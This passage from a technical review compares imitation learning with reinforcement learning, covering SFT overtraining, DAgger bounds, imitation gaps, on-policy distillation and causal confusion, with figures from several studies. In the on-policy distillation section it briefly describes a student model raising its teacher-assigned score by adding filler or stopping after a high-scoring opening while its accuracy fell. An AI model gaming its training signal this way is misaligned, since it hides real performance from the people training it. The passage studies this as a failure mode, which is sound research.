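Language models are well suited to studying this effect because engineers routinely follow SFT with RL. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, varied how long a model imitated before RL began. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on 5,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved five versions of the model, ranging from 1 to 5.8 passes through the examples, and gave each the same 400 steps of RL with a reward for programs that passed all their tests. They ran the whole experiment with three random seeds.

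They scored the models on 40 other problems by two measures. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single answer is correct. *Pass@10* is the probability that at least one of ten answers is correct. To estimate it, they drew n answers to a problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@10 = 1 − C(n − c, 10) / C(n, 10),

where C(n, 10) here means the number of ways to choose 10 answers from n. A model with 2 correct answers out of 20 has a pass@10 of 0.76, so it can score well while usually failing, as long as its answers vary.

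| Passes through the examples | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL, from 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The version that looked best before RL had the lowest peak during RL. Across the 15 combinations of version and seed, the rank correlation between pass@1 before RL and peak pass@10 was −0.75, where −1 means a fully reversed order. The correlation between entropy before RL and peak pass@10 was +0.69.

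Aphale and Liu explain the reversal by the way their RL algorithm, GRPO, learns. It takes eight attempts at a problem and compares each with the group's average, so a group in which all succeed or all fail provides no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸,

which exceeds one half when p is below 0.083. In the run they describe most closely, the longest-trained version had fallen to a pass@1 of 0.02 by step 200, at which point 85% of groups would teach it nothing.

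A shortage of successful attempts may explain why the model had trouble recovering, but something else seems to have started its decline. Before RL, the longest-trained version had the highest pass@1 and the highest pass@10 (0.700). By the same formula, only about 19% of its groups would have been uninformative, compared with 27% for the version trained for one pass. Its pass@1 then fell from 0.187 to 0.085 in the first 50 steps, while it was still above the threshold.

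The size of the effect is also uncertain. The peak scores come from 20 answers per problem, and by that measure the shortest-trained version led the longest-trained by 0.325. When Aphale and Liu drew 128 answers per problem after RL, the lead shrank to 0.044. Every version scored lower on this test than it had before RL, and the longer-trained versions lost the most.

A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no reversal. Longer SFT cut its entropy from 0.399 to 0.185, but its peak pass@10 stayed between 0.861 and 0.891. Aphale and Liu point out that its pass@1 was at least 0.35 at every SFT length, so nearly every group would contain both successes and failures. This is consistent with the sampling argument, because RL requires useful attempts but can work with low entropy if they occur.

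High entropy, conversely, isn't sufficient. Aphale and Liu tried to restore variety to the longest-trained Qwen model with label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model's peak pass@10 fell further, to 0.214. They suggest that the added probability went to irrelevant tokens instead of plausible alternatives. That is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't fit well with the smoothed model's pass@1 of 0.600 before RL, by far the highest in the study. The test used only one seed.

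Other work from 2026 supports this view in less detail. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which presents a model for signal-processing mathematics, reports that the last version saved during SFT was a noticeably worse start for RL than an earlier one, and also attributes this to reduced entropy. *PriFT* (2026) reports that one variant of SFT, DFT, produced a stronger model than standard SFT, but that this model gained less from later RL, especially on pass@16. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), says that long SFT can be worthwhile as the final stage and harmful when RL follows.

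*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) bears more directly on Price and Boutilier's defence. It reports that models after SFT score lower than their base models when both get many attempts. In these cases, then, imitation did stop the student from reaching some solutions it might have found alone.

### Narrower attempts in tool use

Guo and colleagues looked for the same narrowing in models that learn to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Some models imitated expert runs before RL, and others began RL directly. Entropy dropped sharply during RL in the models that had imitated first. The researchers also converted the models' written reasoning into vectors and clustered them by similarity. At the same stage of training, attempts by the models that had imitated first fell into fewer clusters than attempts by the models trained with RL alone, and their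 number of clusters shrank markedly in the later stages.

This comes closer than entropy to measuring variety of strategy, although two clusters may differ more in wording than in approach. But the narrower models did not do worse overall. On ten tests of mathematics and factual questions, imitation followed by RL beat RL alone for all three base models, with average scores of 44.2 to 43.2, 49.9 to 49.0, and 45.7 to 44.9. RL alone scored higher in ALFWorld, a simulated household with long tasks (86.5 to 81.5), and slightly lower in a simulated science laboratory.

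Models trained with RL alone were narrow in their own way, often calling tools with little reasoning in between. On these averages, the loss of variety was smaller than the benefit of a good start, as Price and Boutilier's defence would suggest. The loss could still explain why models that imitate first stop improving, which is how Guo and colleagues interpret it.

### Children who had been taught

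In a well-known human parallel, *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions: it could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. For 25 children, an adult said she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak. The other 60 were split into three groups of 20. With the first group, the adult gave the same lesson but broke off, saying she had forgotten something. With the second, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. With the third, she showed no function. Every child then played alone.

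The children who received the full lesson tried 4.0 kinds of action on average, compared with 5.3 after the interrupted lesson, 5.9 after the accident and 6.2 with no demonstration. They found an average of 0.72 of the three functions other than the squeak, while the other groups averaged between 1.15 and 1.3. They also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% and 38% in the other two groups that had seen it.

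These results support the idea that teaching can prevent discovery by narrowing exploration, but the mechanism differs from cloning. The children in the accident condition had seen the same squeak and still explored widely. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that taught children reason about the teacher. A helpful adult who knew of four functions would have shown all four, so if she shows only one, there are probably no others. After an accident or an interruption, that inference no longer follows.

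A second experiment, with 64 children, supports this explanation. Children who overheard another child being taught found an average of 0.75 of the other functions, close to the 0.50 found by those who were taught directly. Those who overheard an adult being taught found 1.31, perhaps because they assumed that an adult would need to be told different things. A cloned network makes no such inference, so it becomes less likely to try other actions whether its demonstrator was a knowledgeable teacher or someone who found the squeak by accident.

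The effect on children may also be narrower than the original experiment suggests. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 preschoolers with a similar toy. When an adult demonstrated a function and said that this was how to play with the toy, children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action. When children found the function themselves and the adult then said the same thing, they tried 5.8, about as many as children who received no such instruction. After correction for multiple tests, the groups did not differ significantly in the number of functions they discovered.

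In *Informational Trade-offs of Learning from Expert Demonstration*, Gelpi, Tang and Cunningham found that grid-world agents trained only on an expert's games learned to avoid a wolf but not to feed themselves reliably. They compare this result to the toy study. The resemblance is only in the outcome, since these agents had no beliefs about why the expert behaved as it did.

### What would count as evidence

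If too little exploration is the cause, a student that is led to try the better strategy, with nothing else changed, should adopt it through ordinary RL. Students should also stay closer to the teacher's behavior when the better strategy requires many unrewarded departures from it than when it requires one. A student that repeatedly took the shortcut, collected its 22 points and still went back to the wall would be strong evidence against the view.

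The language-model studies can't settle this, because longer imitation changes more than entropy. It also fits the model more closely to the format and wording of the examples, and it may reduce the network's *plasticity*, its ability to learn from new signals. Aphale and Liu also cite researchers who found a similar reversal in mathematics and attributed it to a mismatch between the fixed examples in SFT and the model's own attempts in RL. Any of these could make later RL less effective, even if the drop in entropy had no effect. Aphale and Liu acknowledge that rescuing one of the failed models would be stronger causal evidence, but their attempts did not work.

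Their scores also measure how often a model solves problems, not whether it still solves them the teacher's way. A model that gains little from RL may be stuck with its teacher's strategy, or it may have become harder to train. Telling these apart requires experiments that change what the student tries and then check which strategy it adopts.

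## The view that teacher and student are in different positions

An action that is right for the teacher can be wrong for the student. On this view, a student fails because it is in a different situation from the teacher or lacks information the teacher had, so copying the demonstrations more exactly will not help.

### How errors accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of drift. They count costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over a task of T steps. If a cloned student π departs from the teacher π* with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits, then

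J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the T chances to make an error. The other comes from the number of steps a single error can spoil, because a student that reaches an unfamiliar state may never recover. For some tasks, the performance gap between student and teacher does grow this fast.

The guarantee improves if ε is instead the student's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself:

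J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher could always get back on course within three steps, u would be about 3, however long the task. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

Suppose a student makes an error once in 1,000 steps on average. If every step from the first error onwards costs 1, the expected cost of a 100-step task is 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to 18.8, almost four times as much. If each error instead costs at most 3 in total, the expected cost is at most 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200.

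DAgger aims for the second guarantee, in five steps:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first student learns from the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The student performs the task. In early rounds the teacher may take the controls at some steps, so that a poor student does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet.
3. For every situation that came up, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken.
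4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new student learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the student that does best in validation.

Ross and his co-authors tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human player as the teacher. Cloning did not improve as the player recorded more laps, because the laps were similar and showed few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because it had never seen a jump from that position. DAgger added that position to the training data, and the student learned to get free.

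### When cloning does not drift

For years the T² bound was the main theoretical argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions cloning need not compound errors at all. They assume that the student minimises the usual loss, −ln π(a | s), and that its network is capable of representing the teacher exactly. If the teacher also acts consistently, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

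J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / n.

J is again expected reward, R is the most that a run can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could have learned. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of no more than 10% of R, whether a run lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

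The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until its first departure from the teacher, the student visits exactly the situations the teacher would have visited, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whether one follows the student or the teacher. The student loses at most R on a run with a departure. If 5% of runs contain a departure, it loses at most 5% of R on average, however badly it behaves afterwards. More demonstrations reduce that 5% directly. The older argument multiplied an error rate per step by the square of the task's length.

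Two qualifications apply. If every step can earn up to a point, R grows with the length of the task, so the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. The number of candidate policies also must not grow with the task's length. In practice, this means the same network acts at every step, as it does in most modern systems. Foster and colleagues prove that for these systems, no method that consults the teacher live can beat cloning in every case.

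In their experiments, the loss did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated policy. The cloned kart's failure is compatible with the theorem, because the kart's controller was a linear function of a small image and probably could not represent a human's steering.

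Live correction can still help when the student cannot represent the teacher, or when the teacher's behaviour at one step is hard to copy but the resulting mistake is easy to fix at the next. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step case of this kind in which DAgger needs only a few episodes, while the number cloning needs can be made arbitrarily large.

Work since then has found further exceptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are quantities such as forces or steering angles. This can happen even in stable systems, because the clone's small errors affect what it does next. Demonstrations that cover enough situations prevent the growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that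 a better learning procedure cannot remove this worst case. It instead has the student commit to several actions at a time and adds deliberate exploration to the demonstrations. But the worst case need not be typical, since the walking figure also had continuous actions and its loss stayed flat.

A language model chooses among discrete tokens, so the other assumptions are more likely to fail there. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a teacher that makes mistakes, as models do in long chains of reasoning. It proves a sharp separation between learning from such a teacher's recordings and consulting it live. With live access, a form of on-policy distillation needs resources that grow only polynomially with the length of the task. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) examines whether the student can represent its teacher, which a small model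 copying a large one may well be unable to do.

### A teacher that sees more

The planner that taught the Mario student could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the student saw only features of the screen. Engineers often build teachers like this because a program with information the student lacks, such as a map, can easily generate perfect demonstrations. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a student learns from such a teacher.

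Let S be the full situation, which the teacher sees, and o the part of it that the student sees. If the student has unlimited data and imitates perfectly, its policy is

π_IL(a | o) = E( π_teacher(a | S), over all situations S that look like o ).

The student averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that the student cannot tell apart. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between student and teacher the *imitation gap*.

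Averaging a teacher's good actions can produce a bad policy. In one of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. Suppose that each end is ten cells away and the student can see only one cell ahead. Half the demonstrations from the middle go left and half go right, so a perfect imitator steps left or right at random and needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A student that walked to one end, and turned back if it found nothing, would need 19 on average. The teacher never needs to search, so its demonstrations contain no searching for the student to copy.

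Their *Poisoned Doors* example adds a safe option that the teacher ignores. Opening the first of four doors earns 1 point but requires a code, which is the same in every episode and unknown to the student. The other three doors open without a code. One of them, chosen afresh each episode, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it.

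To the student, all episodes look the same at the start. The teacher's choice falls on doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often, so the best imitation opens each with probability 1/3, and earns on average

⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−2) = −⅔.

Someone who can't see behind the doors does best by entering the code and taking 1 point. The imitator never does this, because the teacher never touches door 1. More demonstrations wouldn't change the proportions, and neither would DAgger, because whenever the student stands in front of the doors, the teacher's label is the door with the 2 points.

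RL after imitation can teach the student to stop guessing, since even a wrong code scores 0. Scoring 1 point is much harder, because the student gets no reward for a partly correct code and a random five-digit guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. The student also starts with almost no tendency to try door 1. In the experiments, the best imitation methods scored −0.59, the best fixed combinations of imitation and RL scored −0.17, and RL alone scored 0. Imitation was therefore not the only obstacle, since RL alone had no bad habit to unlearn and still did not find the code.

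More direct evidence comes from a two-dimensional version of the corridor, in which Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see and left the student's vision unchanged. When both saw equally far, a student trained by cloning did about as well as its own vision allowed. When the teacher saw even slightly further, the student did much worse, although the largest differences in vision did not always give the worst results. If the student's only problem were a lack of exploration, its performance should not have depended so much on what the teacher could see.

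### Copying only what the student could have known

The same paper proposes a method, ADVISOR, that decides separately in each situation whether to imitate. Besides the student's main policy, it trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the student can see. If the auxiliary policy predicts the teacher's action well, the student evidently has the information it needs. If it predicts badly, the teacher is probably using something hidden. The training loss is

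w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (RL loss), with w = exp(−α d),

where d is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the auxiliary policy, and α sets how quickly trust declines.

In front of the doors, the auxiliary policy can assign a probability of at best 1/3 to the teacher's choice, so d is ln 3, or 1.10. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is about 0.01, and the student learns which door to try almost entirely through RL. The keypad code never changes, so a student can learn to predict each digit the teacher would enter. If it predicts each one with probability 0.99, the weight on imitation is 0.96. Using RL for the doors and imitation for the code presumably explains why ADVISOR scored the full 1 point, since trial and error alone had so little chance of finding the code.

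Weihs and colleagues designed some of their tasks to show the gap, so the results on standard tasks are a fairer test. In one, a simulated robot has to reach given coordinates in a realistic building. ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for RL alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. In another, the robot has to find a named type of object. ADVISOR was well ahead of RL alone after a tenth of the training (22.7% to 11.1%), but by the end of training, RL alone was slightly ahead (31.6% to 29.9%). Imitation alone reached 13.6%.

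The weight w depends on whether the student can predict an action, not on whether the action is good. In the maze with the wall route, suppose the student sees everything the teacher sees. The teacher's left turn at the fork is then perfectly predictable, so w is close to 1 and ADVISOR trains the student to turn left. ADVISOR frees the student from instructions it cannot follow, but still trains it to copy an inferior strategy that is easy to follow.

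### Changing the teacher instead

If the teacher is itself a program trained by RL, engineers can train it to behave in ways the student can copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward at every step:

r(s, a) − KL( π_teacher ‖ π_student ).

The teacher loses points for entering situations where the student could not choose the right action. The teacher trains with this penalty, then the student learns to match it on a sample of the situations that came up, and the two steps repeat. Training also pushes the teacher's network directly towards the student's current actions. Producing camera images for the student at every step would be slow, so a third network estimates the student's action from the teacher's data.

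One of their tests resembles the maze with the pits. A short path leads through lava, and only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the short path, and students trained by cloning or DAgger fail to follow it. The penalized teacher walks around the whole area, which is the right strategy for a student that can't see the hazard, and its student reached the goal in every test.

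In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew the distance to each one, and the student had only a camera with a limited field of view. Ordinary teachers flew without regard to where the camera pointed. The new teacher turned the camera in the direction of flight, so the obstacles came into view before the student had to react. Every teacher succeeded more than 98% of the time, but the students differed widely:

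| Training method | Quadrotor success | Drawer-opening success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DAgger | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| New method without the teacher's adjustment | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Full method | 0.46 | 0.88 |

In the drawer task, a robot arm could block its own camera, and the adjusted teacher learned to keep the handle visible. DAgger's poor scores support the mismatch view, because correcting the student along its own path doesn't reveal a pillar it can't see. But the table also shows that much of the improvement, especially in flight, came from a separate part of the method, the sharing of the layers that turn features into actions between teacher and student. The adjustment itself added 8 points in flight (three training runs) and 27 in the drawer task (five runs).

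This remedy cannot be used when the teacher is a person or a fixed set of recordings. It also makes the teacher give up strategies that the student cannot yet follow, including some it might have been able to follow later.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the same text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike in DAgger, each correction covers a whole distribution instead of one action, and fresh answers usually replace the old ones instead of being added to a growing dataset.

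Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that this is also a kind of RL. The quantity that training minimises can be split in two:

KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = −E( ln π_teacher ) − H(π_student).

Minimising it therefore means maximising a reward of ln π_teacher for each token, plus a bonus for the student's entropy. In practice each token receives the score

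A = ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token),

and training makes tokens with higher scores more likely relative to the rest. If the two branches of the maze were tokens, with the student undecided and the teacher turning right once in a hundred times, a left turn would score +0.68 and a right turn −3.91. The 22 points at the end of the shortcut have no effect on either number.

On-policy distillation often works well. In one experiment by Cui and colleagues, a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned from a teacher of the same size that had been through further RL. The student's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But when the researchers gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at the problems it seemed to have missed, and checked the solutions by hand, they found that it had solved every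 problem the trained student had. The training made good answers more frequent, but the student could already produce them. Correcting a student on its own attempts can only work with what those attempts contain, which connects this view to the argument about exploration.

### When the teacher's scores mislead

DAgger relies on the teacher to give a good label in any state the student reaches. A human driver can usually say how to steer back onto the road, but a language model acting as the teacher has to score text it would never have written. Experiments from 2026 show several ways its scores can go wrong.

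Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. Their student was the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models, which averaged 4.5 on seven mathematics tests. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 50.2 raised the student's average to 28.1, while a 4-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 65.4 raised it to only 26.7. The difference between the two trained students is small, but the larger teacher had scored about 15 points higher than the smaller one.

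To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared the average token score A in the student's correct answers with the average in its incorrect ones. The larger teacher consistently gave incorrect answers the higher average. The smaller teacher did so at first but later gave correct answers the higher average, and the student's accuracy then climbed. The larger teacher's disadvantage depended on which student it was paired with. When the student was a version of the same model that had already had further training, and the researchers capped extreme scores, the larger teacher gave better results on three of four competition tests.

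They also describe how a student can raise its average score without reasoning any better. If a wrong answer of 200 tokens has an average score of −0.5, adding 800 tokens of filler that score 0 raises the average to −0.1. The student can also write an opening sentence that the teacher scores highly and stop there. Both happened in their experiments, and accuracy fell as the scores rose.

The collapse that Cui and colleagues studied was more extreme. They trained the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers ran into the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's own answers. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. The measures used in training did not reveal the problem. The loss settled smoothly, and the student became far better at telling the answers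 its teacher scored highly from those its teacher scored poorly.

The cause was already present in the student's answers before training. When Cui and colleagues sorted these answers by the teacher's score, those in the highest-scoring groups were long, repetitive and almost never correct. One likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a passage has repeated a few times, the teacher gives its next word a high probability, even if it would never have started the loop itself. Such answers were rare at first, but each round of training made them more common.

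Leaving out answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four competition tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, although it discarded about 90% of the training answers. Starting instead from a student already trained with SFT raised accuracy to 16.4%, partly because that student was better to begin with. That student also rarely wrote the kind of text on which the teacher's scores were unreliable. A period of plain cloning, the method DAgger was meant to improve on, therefore made it safer to correct the student on its own answers.

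### A teacher that can finish but does not say how

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested whether the teacher's scores fail because the student has reached situations that the teacher can't handle either. Their agents did household chores in ALFWorld, made purchases in WebShop and ran experiments in ScienceWorld, all tasks that take many turns. They found the points where an untrained student with 4 billion parameters disagreed most with its 9-billion-parameter teacher, and had the teacher take over eight times from each point.

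When the teacher took over, it finished more often than the student had from the same points: 44.2% to 39.9% in ALFWorld, 10.2% to 6.1% in WebShop, and 27.5% to 18.6% in ScienceWorld. The teacher could still finish from some of these points, though its lead was narrow in ALFWorld and WebShop, and about nine in ten of its WebShop takeovers failed.

Zhao and Yu attribute the problem to the teacher's scoring, which rates one token at a time without information about how the episode will end. Looking around again is reasonable at almost any single moment, so the scores don't penalize it, even when a long series of such looks uses up all the turns. When the researchers showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers, it lowered its probabilities for the student's hedging words by 8% to 13%, compared with 4% to 5% for the rest of the student's thinking.

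They used this to repair the teacher. They selected successful takeovers without consulting the task's reward, by a vote among the takeovers or with a language model as judge. The original teacher scored the student's episodes with a successful takeover in view, and a copy of the teacher learned to give the same scores without it. Students then trained with the copy. Their success rates were 81.9%, 55.9% and 47.8% in the three environments, compared with 65.8%, 34.6% and 34.6% with the original teacher. They also ran out of turns about half as often:

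| Episodes that ran out of turns | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher acting alone | 39.8% | 56.7% | 35.7% |
| Student of the original teacher | 34.3% | 55.9% | 31.9% |
| Student of the repaired teacher | 19.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% |

The first two rows suggest a simpler reading than the one Zhao and Yu emphasise. The original teacher dawdled when it acted alone, and its student dawdled about as much. The scores may have accurately passed on the teacher's usual behaviour, while the takeovers showed how it acted when it performed well. A control experiment fits this reading. Just fine-tuning the teacher on its selected takeovers raised its student's success in ALFWorld from 65.8% to 76.8%, about two-thirds of the full improvement, and accounted for roughly half of the improvement in the other two environments. The remainder came from the informed scores, so short-sighted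 scoring probably matters as well.

### What correction can and cannot repair

Correcting the student on its own path helps most against drift when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly or the teacher makes mistakes. The teacher must be able to judge well in the situations the student reaches, which is harder for a language model than for a human driver.

DAgger does not give the student information it lacks. The DAgger-trained quadrotor still could not see the pillars, and a student given live labels at the poisoned doors would still learn only to guess. Those cases require ignoring some of the teacher's labels, changing the teacher, or letting the student observe more.

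It also doesn't change the target. Both of Ross and colleagues' bounds measure the student's cost against the teacher's, and Foster and colleagues' theorem holds for any consistent teacher, good or bad. Richer feedback would include how much reward the teacher expects to follow from each possible action, which would give the student some information about the task itself. Foster and colleagues prove that such feedback makes learning far faster in some tasks, provided the student chooses which situations to ask about. Ordinary DAgger and on-policy distillation don't provide this feedback.

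A mismatch can therefore explain why a student does worse than its teacher, but not why a student with the same information as its teacher keeps to the wall route.

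## The view that narrow demonstrations teach the wrong rule

Suppose the teacher in the maze turns left at the fork only because there are pits on the right. If every recorded maze has those pits, the recordings fit two rules equally well, "keep away from pits" and "always turn left". Even a student that sees everything the teacher sees could learn either one. The difference would appear only in a maze without pits, where the teacher would take the short branch for 22 points and a student that had learned "always turn left" would still follow the wall for 10.

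On this view, when several rules fit the demonstrations, the network learns whichever fits best or is easiest for it to represent, and this may not be the rule the teacher followed.

### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the standard example. A car learns to drive by copying a human driver, who brakes for pedestrians. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the car's camera shows the dashboard as well as the road, the car can predict most of the braking from the light and may never learn to look for pedestrians. Covering the dashboard forces the car to use the road, so it drives better even though it has less information.

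Training favours the light because a student can fit the recording better by watching it than by watching the road. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, including five stops of 20 frames each, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong at the first frame of each stop and at the frame just after it, so it makes 10 errors and is right 99% of the time. A student that watches the road has to recognise pedestrians in images, and if it gets 2% of frames wrong, it fits the recording less well. But once a student that follows the light is driving, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car never stops for anyone.

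Researchers call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the student relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action without causing it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the symptom as low error on recordings and poor performance in use. New recordings of the same driver would not reveal the fault, because the light predicts braking in those too. This student fails because it relies on an input the teacher never needed, unlike the student at the poisoned doors, which failed because it saw less than its teacher.

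*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other forms of the same fault. A driving policy given its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A "copycat" policy given its recent history learns to repeat its last action. The paper analyses one shortcut in which the network's inputs already include part of the right answer. Copying that input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

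DAgger can help, because it brings the student towards a pedestrian while the light is off and supplies the label "brake". *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls this remedy general but demanding, and adds that nobody has shown any of the less demanding ones to work on more than one form of the problem. De Haan and co-authors proposed a method that, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarises it, separates the input into distinct factors, trains a policy that can work with any subset of them, and tries the policy out in the environment to find the right subset. With ten factors there are 1,024 subsets. De Haan's team had validated the method only in simplified settings that imitated the natural problem.

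Engineers can usually choose how a run begins. Pfrommer and colleagues use this choice to work out which inputs to hide, without consulting the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

### Robots that memorise the scene

Many current robots run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, researchers have reported success rates above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that these scores largely reflect rote memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set. In its tests, success rates fell to as low as zero when the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings changed. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after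 a different object replaced the target.

The brake-light argument suggests how this could happen. If each scene in the demonstrations appears with only one task, a student can determine the right movements from the picture alone and ignore the instruction without increasing its loss. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites several studies that fit this account, in which general-purpose robot policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint or barely responded to changes in wording.

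A robot that scores low after a change may have learned the wrong rule, but it may also have failed because the new position is harder to reach or because small errors built up. A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), measures how far each policy's score falls from its own score in undisturbed conditions. This distinguishes a policy that drops from 95% to 40% from one that drops from 45% to 40%, but it does not identify the cause. A robot that smoothly carries out the old task after receiving a new instruction is stronger evidence of a wrong rule, because its motor skills are clearly intact.

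### Whether copying itself is at fault

All this evidence comes from students that learned by imitation, so the problem could be imitation itself rather than narrow data. Researchers have debated this mainly in the context of language models, which can learn the same task by SFT or by RL.

The best-known case against imitation is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In one, the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards, using each exactly once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a king, an 8, a 3 and a 2 could make 24 as 10 + 8 + 3 × 2 under the training rule, and as (13 + 3) × 2 − 8 under the test rule.

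In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" as its possible actions and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text-only version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues gave every model some SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the results under the changed rule, in percent. The card scores are success rates, and the navigation scores are per-step accuracy.

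| Task under the new rule | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Changes in appearance had similar effects. Training on black suits with RL raised the models' success with red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training in New York with RL raised the score on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

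The models trained with RL had also seen only one rule. If narrow data were enough to explain the decline, they should have become worse at following the new rule too, but they became slightly better. This is the best evidence that copying itself causes the decline.

But the two methods differed in more than their objective. During RL the model could revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker, and the gains depended heavily on these revisions. With one attempt, RL improved performance on the text card game under the new rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts. RL also failed to improve the model without some SFT first, because the original model's output was rambling and ignored the required format. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. RL can also produce wrong rules, as it did in the agent that followed an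 anti-expert.

### The reward hidden in supervised fine-tuning

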